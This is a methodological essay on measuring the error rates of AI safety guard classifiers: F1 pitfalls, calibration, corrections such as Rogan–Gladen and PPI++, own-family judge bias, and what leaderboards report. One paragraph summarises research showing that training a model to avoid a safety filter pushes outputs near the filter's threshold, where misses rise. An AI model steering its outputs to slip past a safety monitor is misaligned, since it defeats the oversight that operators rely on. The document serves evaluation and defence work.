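Llama Guard's ten published F1 scores range from 44.4% to 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, but chance could produce most or all of that spread. In a subset of average size, 54 responses, with half of them unsafe, chance alone would give F1 a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The subsets also differ in how many responses are unsafe, which changes F1 even when recall and specificity stay the same. Liu and colleagues don't report these counts, so the figures here are calculated from their F1 scores. One HarmBench classifier had an F1 of 92.8% on Koala's responses, which is possible only if at least 32 of the 59 were unsafe. All nine guards' scores on Llama 2's 69 responses are consistent with as few as six being unsafe, though more are possible.

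A low share of unsafe responses would explain why eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2. It would also explain why Llama Guard had its worst F1 and its best ECE on the same subset. Suppose seven of the 69 responses were unsafe, and Llama Guard flagged two of those and nothing else. Its F1 would be 44.4%, as published, but it would classify about 93% of the responses correctly, and a confident guard with accuracy that high has a low ECE.

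The 39-point gap in ECE between Llama 2's and Solar's responses is too large to be due to chance, even though small subsets inflate ECE. But different proportions of unsafe responses could account for much of it. If many of Solar's responses were unsafe and Llama Guard confidently labeled most of them safe, its ECE on Solar's responses would be high even if its recall were the same for both models.

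Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise poorly when their training responses come from a single model. They note that Llama Guard was trained on responses from internal Llama checkpoints and the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of models. Consistent with this, WildGuard's F1 varies by 14.5 points, compared with 58.1 for Aegis Defensive.

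Other results fit the explanation badly. Llama Guard's F1 was lowest on Llama 2's responses, where the explanation implies it should do well. WildGuard's ECE varied by 28 points between subsets, compared with about 19 for each Aegis guard. The HarmBench classifiers' results are also weak support, because HarmBench used this dataset for validation when fine-tuning its Llama 2 classifiers. A direct test would be to train two copies of one guard on equally many examples, one on a single model's responses and the other on several models', and then compare their recall and specificity for each source family.

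### Newer evidence with balanced labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels and removes the problem of class mix by including equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of attack and attacked model. The judges' accuracy still depended strongly on which model wrote the response, and many judges came close to random guessing. The effect of an attack also varied by model, so no single correction for "responses under attack" would work. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge.

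This is better evidence that error rates differ by source than the 2024 results, but it comes from attacks, and judges may be more consistent on ordinary responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, describes responses to attacks as harder for both people and machines to judge. Its panel of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to cancel part of this error, but warns that the error may not cancel fully because it may vary between systems.

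One reason a guard might make more errors on one family than another is the wording of refusals. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Pinneri and Louizos's paraphrase study also found that one guard scored two harmless refusals very differently. If a family usually words its refusals in a way that the guard scores badly, the guard may count them as unsafe.

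Guards also rely on the prompt when they should be judging the response. Liu and colleagues replaced the responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with a single space. Three versions of Llama Guard rated these blank responses 62% to 63% likely to be safe, on average, after safe prompts, but only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. This suggests that a guard could wrongly flag refusals and other safe answers to unsafe prompts, though a blank response is not itself a refusal. Models that refuse more often produce more of these answers, so they could have more of them wrongly flagged.

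Training can also affect the guard's errors. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a model to avoid a safety filter often moves its outputs close to the filter's threshold, where misses and false alarms are both more likely. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, they tested a training method that steers outputs away from the threshold. They didn't compare the guard's error rates across families, so this is only a plausible explanation for differences between families. It is still a good reason not to score a model with the guard that helped train it.

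### Do judges favour their own family?

A guard built on Llama might also be more lenient towards Llama's responses. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from general-purpose models that grade the quality of answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. But that average includes each judge's own answers, which judges ranked 1.22 places higher. The result could therefore come from judges preferring their own answers, without any added preference for those of other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by never having a judge score its own output. It also points out that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, since a judge's family may have written the better answers.

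*Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality and finds that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge raised its own family's win rate by 3.8 percentage points compared with the other judges, a Llama judge raised its family's by 2.6, and a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8.

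*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in a more careful comparison. Three models answered each question, and the analysis measured how far a judge's score for one answer was from that judge's average for all three. It then subtracted the same difference in the human scores, to account for real differences in quality, and the average difference among judges from other families. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any family, well within the range expected by chance.

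None of these results comes from guard models giving safe or unsafe verdicts, so they don't justify assuming that a Llama-based guard favours Llama, or adjusting its scores by a fixed amount. The same study design would work for guards, with human safety labels in place of human quality scores.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the evaluator knows the guard's recall and specificity on a family's responses, solving the earlier equation for $\theta$ gives the true unsafe rate:

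$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is (0.108 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 for family A and (0.078 − 0.02) ÷ 0.58 for family B, which both equal 10%. The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges.

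The denominator is Youden's J, or recall minus false-positive rate. When it is near zero, the correction has almost nothing to work with.

Correcting every family's results with the same pair of error rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose the evaluator pools labelled responses from A and B and finds an average recall of 75%. The corrected rates would be 12.1% for A and 7.9% for B, which widens the gap between two equally safe families from 3 points to about 4.

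*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points of accuracy.

| | Maths, Mistral judge | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
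| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges ranked the worse model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large for the Mistral judge and 1.6 times as large for the Gemma judge. Youden's J for the Mistral judge was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. The separate correction was less biased but too imprecise to be useful in practice, with a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points for the Mistral judge. PPI++ (explained below) ranked the better model ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true value. The Gemma judge was almost as wrong about Gemma 3's position as the Mistral judge was, so own-family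 bias doesn't explain the result.

For maths, the data showed no clear difference in J between the two models, yet using the same error rates for both still nearly doubled the error. A small labelled sample can easily miss a difference large enough to distort a close comparison.

Fiedler's judges marked answers right or wrong rather than safe or unsafe, but the same arithmetic applies to a guard. Its error rates therefore have to come from human labels on each family's own responses. The evaluator should draw a random sample from each family and include responses that the guard didn't flag, because labelling only flagged responses would reveal false alarms but none of the misses. The people labelling should not see the guard's verdict or the model's name.

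Lee and colleagues tested separate corrections on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. For each of six models, they used 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% to test the corrected win rate. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials.

### How the labelled sample adds uncertainty

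The corrected rate is uncertain because the recall and specificity behind it are estimates. With $q_1$ for recall, $q_0$ for specificity and $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses the guard judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of responses that humans labeled safe and unsafe. Running the guard on more responses shrinks only the term with $n$. Dividing by $J^2$ magnifies every source of error more when the guard is weak.

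For family B, with 100 safe and 100 unsafe labelled responses, the corrected rate would be 10% plus or minus about 4.6 points, however many responses the guard judged. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because 90% of the responses are safe. If estimated specificity were 99% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be 11.5%, and at 97% it would be 8.4%. With a fixed labelling budget, labelling about 2.6 safe responses for each unsafe one would give the narrowest interval.

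Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labelled sample differently. It starts from the unsafe rate that people found in the sample and adjusts for how the guard's verdicts in the sample differ from its verdicts on all responses:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{guard rate overall} - \text{guard rate in sample})$$

Suppose people find 105 unsafe responses among 1,000 from family B. The guard flags 8.2% of the same 1,000, but 7.8% of all B's responses. The sample seems to contain slightly too many unsafe responses, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls from 10.5% to 10.1%. A refinement called PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to minimise the estimate's variance. Here $\lambda$ would be about 0.73, which gives 10.2%.

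The next table compares the methods for the two example families. It assumes that people label 1,000 random responses from each family and that the guard judges so many more that adding to them would not noticeably change the margins. The margins are 95% intervals around a true rate of 10%.

| Method | Family A (recall 90%) | Family B (recall 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
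| Correction formula | ±1.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 points | ±1.4 points |

For family B, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the guard. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving a weak guard less weight. Even so, the margin on the difference between A and B would be about 1.7 points, so this sample couldn't distinguish two families whose true rates differ by one point.

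*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the correction formula models the judge's error rates, while PPI only corrects its average bias. Fiedler reports that the same paper found PPI++ more precise than the correction formula.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the formula because, unlike PPI, it stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the test set have different shares of correct answers. Fiedler prefers PPI++ because the formula's advantage depends on stable error rates, which may change from one model to the next. If the evaluator labels a random sample of each family's current responses, the shares match and PPI++ is the better choice. If the only labels come from an earlier test of the same family with a different mix of prompts, the formula is safer, provided the guard's recall and specificity haven't changed.

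Standard PPI also assumes that earlier results don't affect what the evaluator labels next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where the choice of models to compare depends on earlier human votes.

### When an uncorrected ranking holds

If recall and specificity are the same for every family and J is above zero, the guard ranks the families correctly, apart from sampling error. The measured gaps between them are still too small, because each is the true gap multiplied by J. With the error rates of the MLCommons panel, J is 0.46, and systems with true unsafe rates of 10% and 20% would have measured rates of 42.5% and 47.0%. A reader would think the systems are almost equally safe and that both are far less safe than they are.

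If the guard's error rates may differ between families, the evaluator can check whether any plausible values would reverse the order. Suppose specificity is 98% and recall could be anywhere from 60% to 90% on either family. A measured rate of 30% then implies a true rate between 32% and 48%, and a measured rate of 5% implies one between 3% and 5%. These ranges are far apart, so the order holds. For measured rates of 10.8% and 7.8%, the ranges are 10% to 15% and 7% to 10%, so the two families could have the same true rate of 10%.

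Comparisons within one model are usually more reliable because the source of the text stays the same. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared attack success under two conditions for the same model and attack, then rescored the same responses with different judges. Changing from one GPT-5 judge to a stricter one lowered the measured success rate by 6.8 points on average and by as much as 22, but the direction of the difference between the two conditions stayed the same for every pair of model and attack. A panel of four judges also agreed on the direction, although they disagreed about whether a working code framework without the harmful part counts as a successful attack.

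### When more guards help

Taking a majority vote among several guards can make verdicts more accurate, but it doesn't make the comparison between families fairer if every guard misses more unsafe responses from the same family. Suppose 10% of each family's responses are unsafe, and three guards each have 90% recall on family A, 60% recall on family B, and 98% specificity on both. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote raises recall to 97% on A but only 65% on B. The measured unsafe rates are then 9.8% for A and 6.6% for B, so the false gap grows from 3.0 points with one guard to 3.2 with the vote.

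A second guard helps if it has low recall on a different family from the first. If the second guard has 60% recall on A and 90% on B, averaging the two guards' measured rates gives 9.3% for both families. This removes the gap, although the average is still below the true rate of 10%.

Choosing guards with different base models may make such differences more likely, but guards from different developers can also share mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that juries of several models agreed with people more than single judges did, but even the best juries were sensitive to superficial wording. Agreement among guards is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is right. If three guards rank one family safest, they may all be missing the same kind of harmful response, and only human labels on that family's responses can rule this out.

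## What should a report that compares model families contain?

A report that compares guard families should state exactly which guards the evaluator tested and how, give both error rates for every family member, and include enough data for someone else to regroup the results. Four public leaderboards each include some of this information, but none includes all of it. Much of what's missing would be easy to add, since an evaluator who has run the guards already has it.

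### What current leaderboards publish

The GuardBench leaderboard, which grew out of a 2024 conference paper by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez, lists 15 guards. They include six versions of Granite Guardian, four of Llama Guard and two of ShieldGemma, so readers can compare guards within a family. Each guard has one F1 score for English responses and one for prompts in each of five languages, and the ranking uses the average of the six. The leaderboard gives neither recall nor FPR, so readers can't tell whether a guard is better or merely stricter. It lists results for individual datasets as "coming soon".

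Prompts also count five times as much as responses in the average. MD-Judge, whose developers trained it to classify responses, has the second-highest F1 on English responses. It ranks eleventh overall because its F1 on prompts in the four other languages is only 66 to 72.

HiveTrace, which also develops guards, runs a leaderboard called Guardrate. The score for each dataset is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity (1 − FPR):

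$$S = \frac{2 \cdot \text{recall} \cdot (1-\text{FPR})}{\text{recall} + (1-\text{FPR})}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. A program that flags everything scores zero, whereas its F1 on a balanced dataset would be 0.67. HiveTrace combines the datasets on each topic with another harmonic mean, then combines the topics with a geometric mean. A single bad topic therefore clearly lowers the final score. With ten topics, a guard that scores 0.9 on nine and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.72, compared with 0.82 under a plain average.

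The formula treats misses and false alarms alike. A guard with 90% recall and a 30% FPR scores 0.79, the same as one with 70% recall and a 10% FPR. Guardrate plots the two error rates separately, so readers can tell such guards apart. HiveTrace acknowledges that it publishes no confidence intervals or sample sizes, and that small differences in rank may therefore be due to chance.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares HiveTrace's own small guard with 34 others on 19 groups of benchmarks. The guard ranks third overall, but fifth without the three groups that HiveTrace wrote itself. The paper reports both results, which is good practice for any developer that ranks its own product.

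*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, gives the fullest account of a test setup. The company ran each guard on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and published the prompt templates and policies it used. It ranks the guards by average F1 and also reports recall, specificity and response time. The company partnered with NVIDIA, whose guards fill at least six rows if reasoning modes are counted separately, but describes the analysis as independent.

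Artificial Analysis doesn't explain how it counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label or outputs that its software couldn't read. Its article names Ai2 as the source of both WildGuard and WildGuardTest but doesn't mention that WildGuard may have an advantage on that dataset. The article also gives no confidence intervals and doesn't cover responses.

*CircleGuardBench*, from the guard developer White Circle, combines accuracy and speed in one score. It multiplies a guard's F1 scores and lowers the product for failed evaluations and slow responses. A perfect guard at the slowest acceptable speed scores 0.7. If the product contained two F1 scores, a fast guard with 0.84 on both would score 0.71 and rank above it. That ranking may suit a live chat service, but not an operator who checks messages overnight. White Circle released the benchmark alongside two of its own guards, which it says outperform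 several competitors.

None of the four leaderboards measures calibration or compares guards at a matched FPR.

### Identifying the guards and the test

A report needs to state which meaning of "family" it uses and give each guard's base model. Otherwise readers may treat related guards as independent evidence, or attribute the effects of safety training to the base model. A guard's version number isn't enough to identify its base model. According to Wu and colleagues, Meta built the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.2 and the 8B version on Llama 3.1.

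A model's exact version matters as much as its family name. On GuardBench, the 2B Granite Guardian has an average F1 of 79.2 in version 3.0 and 84.3 in version 3.1. If a table lists only "Granite Guardian 2B", a competitor with an F1 of 82 could look better or worse than IBM's model, depending on which version the evaluator tested.

For guards that accept a custom policy, the report should print the policy used. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has been tested at least four times, under four different policies. Two of these are already described. For the other two, *YuFeng-XGuard* used the labelling standards for its own training data, and Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy. A difference between two of these results could come entirely from the policy.

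A report should state which labels it counts as unsafe, because this choice can change which family scores higher. *OpenGuardrails* reports that on OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 79.5, while the 8B Qwen3Guard has 68.8 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 81.3 if it counts as safe.

Evaluators also need to report how they handled unreadable outputs. Oblakov and colleagues score a guard only on items where it gives a usable verdict, while Young apparently counted unreadable outputs as errors. In Young's test, the smaller Granite guard's recall is 50% if its unreadable outputs count as misses, 80% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 87% if the system blocks them.

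A report should name the release, split and label column of each benchmark, because the benchmark's name alone can be ambiguous. On OpenAI Moderation, Oblakov and colleagues and *OpenGuardrails* report F1 scores within a point of each other for both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. On ToxicChat, their scores differ by 24 points for Llama Guard 3 (29.9 in one and 53.8 in the other) and by 27 for WildGuard. The close match on OpenAI Moderation suggests that the teams set up the guards similarly but used different parts or labels of ToxicChat, which has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking.

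### Reporting errors and confidence

The report should give recall and FPR together, with the number of safe and unsafe items used to calculate them. A reader who sees only F1 can conclude the opposite of what happened. When Oblakov and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on Russian requests, its F1 rose from 0.49 on plain requests to 0.78 on requests disguised by methods such as transliteration, as if the disguises made harmful requests easier to detect.

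Most of that increase comes from the mix of items. Harmful requests made up 7.5% of the plain set and 43% of the disguised one. That change alone would have raised F1 to about 0.72. The rest came mostly from the guard becoming stricter, since its recall rose from 62% to 84% and its FPR from 7% to 24%. In the same suite, the guards with the three highest F1 scores on the English part of XSafety each flagged at least 97% of the safe items.

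Recall at a matched FPR belongs beside the default figures, so that readers don't mistake a strict threshold for better detection.

For calibration, the report should state where the confidence scores came from, how many bins the evaluator used and how uncertain the expected calibration error (ECE) is. It should give the ECE before and after recalibration, the fitted temperature and the data used to fit it. The evaluator should recalibrate every guard the same way, so that no developer gains by recalibrating only its own. The report should also break down the ECE by verdict and by true label, because opposite errors can cancel out in a single ECE.

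### Showing what lies behind a family result

A report should give the score of every family member tested, along with the family mean. On GuardBench, the six Granite Guardians average 83.7 and the four Llama Guards average 74.4. The individual scores also show that every Granite Guardian on the leaderboard (lowest score 79.2) outscored every Llama Guard (highest score 78.3). The choice of model within a family matters too, since Granite's scores span seven points. The leaderboard doesn't include Llama Guard 4, so the comparison doesn't cover it.

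For each model, the report should say whether overlap between the training data and the benchmark is documented, was checked for and not found, or is impossible to check. These lead to different conclusions, and the last is common. Wu and colleagues list only in-house data for Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples, and partly in-house data for YuFeng-XGuard's 2.8 million, so an outsider can't rule out that either set resembles a given benchmark. A blank cell would wrongly suggest that someone had checked and found no overlap.

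Oblakov and colleagues mark the results in their table where the test set overlaps with a guard's training data. Their own guard caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections, but they mark that figure because at least 27.1% of the test set overlaps with the guard's training data. They also mark the result for NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron guard on Aegis 2.0. Readers can then discount the marked results and still use the rest of each row.

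The report should also list which harms each family's policy covers, so that readers don't mistake a narrow policy for poor detection. *CircleGuardBench* provides a useful example, a table of harms with a column for each provider. According to that table, Llama Guard covers defamation and privacy violations but not profanity, while OpenAI's moderation service covers only profanity out of these three.

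When a guard scores responses, the report should break down its error rates by the model that wrote them, because response style can change these rates greatly. HiveTrace's guard flagged 4.3% of the safe responses in one Russian test set and 56% of those in another, where chatbots had stayed in character after a role-play attack. It flagged 22 of 40 safe refusals in the second set. A chatbot that tends to refuse in character could therefore look dangerous in this guard's results even if it never gave harmful help.

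That result is a reason to be cautious about other guards, but it doesn't estimate how they would perform. The second set has only 71 safe responses, and Oblakov and colleagues passed each one to the guard as if a user had written it.

The evaluator should release each guard's verdict and unsafe score for every item. Another researcher can then regroup the guards, check which mistakes they share, change the label rule or match the false positive rates without running anything again.

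A report can include item-level results even when licences restrict the benchmarks. Some of the seven benchmarks in *Safety-Flag* limit access or commercial use, so Hu released item numbers, labels, verdicts and confidence scores without the original text. Hu also had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On five of them, the models' agreement with the published labels was high (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.84). On Aegis it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed closely with each other. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent guard errors on Aegis are disputes about the label.

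### Backing from statistics and medicine

No established standard covers comparisons of guard families. Consistent practices for AI evaluation in general are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on a draft guide by March 2026. Still, several of the conventions above have support from neighbouring fields.

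*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. When questions come in related groups, the standard error has to account for the grouping. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, doing so tripled the standard error compared with treating the questions as independent.

The 2,756 harmful disguised requests in HiveTrace's suite are variants of 345 originals, eight for each, with a few missing. Qwen3Guard's 8B version caught 85% of these variants. Treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of 1.3 points. If the guard always got all eight variants of a request right or all eight wrong, the margin would be 3.8 points. The correct figure is between the two, and calculating it requires the item-level verdicts.

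Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of their scores and $r$ is the correlation between their results on the same questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Suppose two guards differ by 5 points and each score has a standard error of 2 points. Ignoring the correlation between their scores on the same items gives a 95% margin of 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 3.9 points and the difference is significant. Miller suggests reporting the correlation too. The formula works for accuracy, recall and FPR because they are averages over items. It is easier to get an interval for F1, which isn't such an average, by resampling the items.

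NIST's *New Report*, which announced the institute's guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider range. Claims about guard families nearly always concern the wider range, so they need the wider interval. The guide recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. It demonstrates mixed models (the hierarchical models described earlier) on 22 language models.

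Medicine has more detailed rules, because doctors have long used models that turn patient data into a probability. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of such a model should report. The list came from two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 participants, and a consensus meeting. The items cover calibration, recalibration and differences in performance between groups of patients. A companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data from several hospitals or countries (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*).

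Patients from one hospital are like responses from one chatbot, since both are groups of cases that a classifier has to judge. The medical checklists therefore support breaking results down by source family. They don't address averaging over related classifiers, as a guard-family mean does.

| Convention | Closest outside guidance | Strength of the backing |
|---|---|---|
| Item counts and confidence intervals | Miller; Collins and colleagues | Direct |
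| Calibration and recalibration | Collins and colleagues | Direct for reporting them, none for treating rival guards alike |
| Paired comparisons | Miller | Direct |
| Release of item-level results | Collins and colleagues ask whether data and code are available | Partial |
| Thresholds and label rules | Collins and colleagues ask how developers chose any threshold | By analogy |
| Unreadable outputs | Collins and colleagues ask how researchers handled missing data | By analogy |
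| Training overlap | Collins and colleagues define test data as separate from training data | Direct in principle |
| Breakdown by source family | Debray and colleagues, for hospitals and countries | By analogy |
| Recall at a matched FPR | None of these documents | Inference from guard results |
| Base lineage, family means and policy coverage | None of these documents | Inference from guard results |

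Collins and colleagues suggest assessing calibration with a plot of predicted against observed frequencies and a smooth curve through the individual cases. For guards, such a plot would avoid having to choose bins and would show where on the scale the scores are miscalibrated. It would complement the ECE, though a guard that scores nearly every item close to 0 or 1 leaves little data for the middle of the curve.

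A checklist doesn't guarantee good reports. The first TRIPOD checklist, for studies of medical prediction models, appeared in 2015, and Collins and colleagues cite many later reviews that found key details missing from such studies. Leaderboards have an advantage because their operators can refuse entries that lack the required fields.

### A sample table for three families

Oblakov and colleagues publish both error rates for several members of three guard families, all on the same items. The table below gives the results for their 4,579 undisguised Russian requests, of which 345 are harmful. The information about base models comes from Wu and colleagues, except for Llama Guard 4, whose base *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) identifies more exactly as Llama 4 Scout. The margins are 95% intervals calculated from the item counts, assuming that every guard gave a usable verdict on nearly every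 item. A dash means no published figure for these items.

| Guard | Base model | Recall, default | FPR, default | Recall at 3% FPR | ECE, raw | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Llama 3.2 | 68% ± 5 | 9% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | 57% ± 5 | 2% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Llama 4 Scout | 62% ± 5 | 7% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard, mean of three | | 62% | 6% | – | – | – |
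| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Qwen3 | 86% ± 4 | 7% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Qwen3 | 91% ± 3 | 4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Qwen3 | 92% ± 3 | 3% | 92% | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard, mean of three | | 90% | 5% | – | – | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B) | Qwen3 | 88% ± 3 | 3% | 88% | – | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Qwen3 | 90% ± 3 | 3% | 90% | – | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard, mean of two | | 89% | 3% | 89% | – | – |

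Three guards have a default FPR of about 3%, so their default results also go in the matched column. Their FPRs match only to within rounding, and a proper match would set the thresholds on separate safe messages. Hu's ECE of 15.5% for the 8B Llama Guard 3 doesn't belong in the calibration column, because it comes from English items with a different mix of safe and unsafe text.

The label rule for Qwen3Guard is most likely the strict one. Oblakov and colleagues measured an F1 of 66.1 for the smallest version on OpenAI Moderation. That is close to the 66.5 that *OpenGuardrails* reports for strict mode and well below the 77.6 it reports for loose mode. The test set is private, so the guards probably didn't train on it, but outsiders can't check its labels.

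| Claim that the table supports | Claim that it does not support |
|---|---|
| On these Russian requests, at default settings, each of the five Alibaba guards caught at least about 18 points more of the harmful requests than any of the three Llama Guards. | Alibaba's guards detect harm better than Meta's. |
| The 8B Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the 0.6B version. | Larger guards are better than smaller ones. |
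| Two Alibaba product lines built on Qwen3 had similar recall. | Qwen3 is a better base for a guard than Llama. |

The table doesn't support the broad claim about Alibaba and Meta because it covers only one language and one labelling policy. Llama Guard's developers may, for example, have put less effort into Russian.

The table's own results contradict the claim about size. The 1B Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful requests than the 8B version but also flagged more safe ones, which suggests a stricter threshold rather than an effect of size.

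Two other guards in the same test are evidence against the claim about base models. NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron guard, built on Llama 3.1, had a recall of 74%, well above that of any Llama Guard. A small PolyGuard built on a Qwen model had a recall of 78%. Both had an FPR of about 4%. The gap between these two guards is much smaller than the gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, even though their base models also come from different families, so safety training probably explains a good part of the larger gap.

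Oblakov and colleagues also prompted the untuned 0.6B Qwen3 model in English to act as a guard. It missed 93% of the harmful requests in the wider Russian set, compared with 11% for the guard they had trained from it. They changed the prompt as well as the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a Qwen3 base doesn't make a good guard by itself.

### What the conventions cost

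Human labelling takes the most work, and it matters most when a guard is used to compare chatbots. Estimating a recall of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 unsafe responses from each source family. If 10% of responses are unsafe, the evaluator has to label about 2,500 random responses per family, or 10,000 for four families. At 30 seconds each, that is 83 hours for one person, and twice as much if two people label every response. Labelling a larger share of flagged responses than unflagged ones, then correcting for the uneven sampling, would reduce the total.

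A team without human labels can still publish the guard's verdicts if it calls them flag rates. For example, it can report that Llama Guard 4 flagged 5% of model A's responses and 8% of model B's, but it would need human labels to claim that model A is safer.

Closed services that return no scores leave gaps in the calibration columns. Marking each gap with a dash is better than leaving out products that many operators use, and it shows providers what their customers can't check.

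Disputed family boundaries are easier to handle. NVIDIA built its two Aegis guards on Llama Guard, as their full names on GuardBench indicate. Treating them as a separate family gives Llama Guard an average F1 of 74.4, almost the same as MD-Judge's 74.3. Counting them as Llama Guards raises that average to 76.7, a clear lead over MD-Judge. Granite Guardian comes first either way. The evaluator can calculate both versions in minutes and base the headline claim on results that hold in both.

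The demand for a single number is harder to satisfy. Many readers will look at only one column, and they may leave a leaderboard without a ranking for one with a worse ranking. But any single score depends on a judgment about how much each error matters. Hu calculated the weighted error of six general-purpose models under 15 combinations of prevalence and the relative weight of a miss. Three different models had the lowest weighted error, depending on the combination.

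A leaderboard can give a single number for a stated use, such as the expected loss per message when 1% of messages are unsafe and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If one ranking has to serve everyone, the harmonic mean of recall and specificity is a better choice than F1, because it doesn't depend on the share of unsafe items and is zero for a guard that flags everything. The next two columns should still show recall and FPR.

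### A minimum version for small teams

A small team can leave out recalibration, mixed models and, if it tests only prompts, the breakdown by source family. The following would fit on one page and a data file:

- the exact name, version and base model of each guard, and the family members the team did not test
- the test set's release, split and label column, with the template, policy and label rule for each guard
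- six counts per guard: flagged, allowed and unreadable, for the safe items and for the unsafe ones
- known training overlap, including "not checked" where that is the case
- a file with each item's number, true label and verdict, and the unsafe score if the guard returns one

A reader can use the six counts to calculate recall, FPR, F1 and approximate intervals, apply a different rule to unreadable outputs, and estimate precision at the prevalence of harmful content in their own traffic. They can use the score file to calculate the ECE or match the FPRs.

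If the team has time for one more step, it should collect more safe messages. Even with no false alarms on 300 safe messages, the true FPR could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million safe messages a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.
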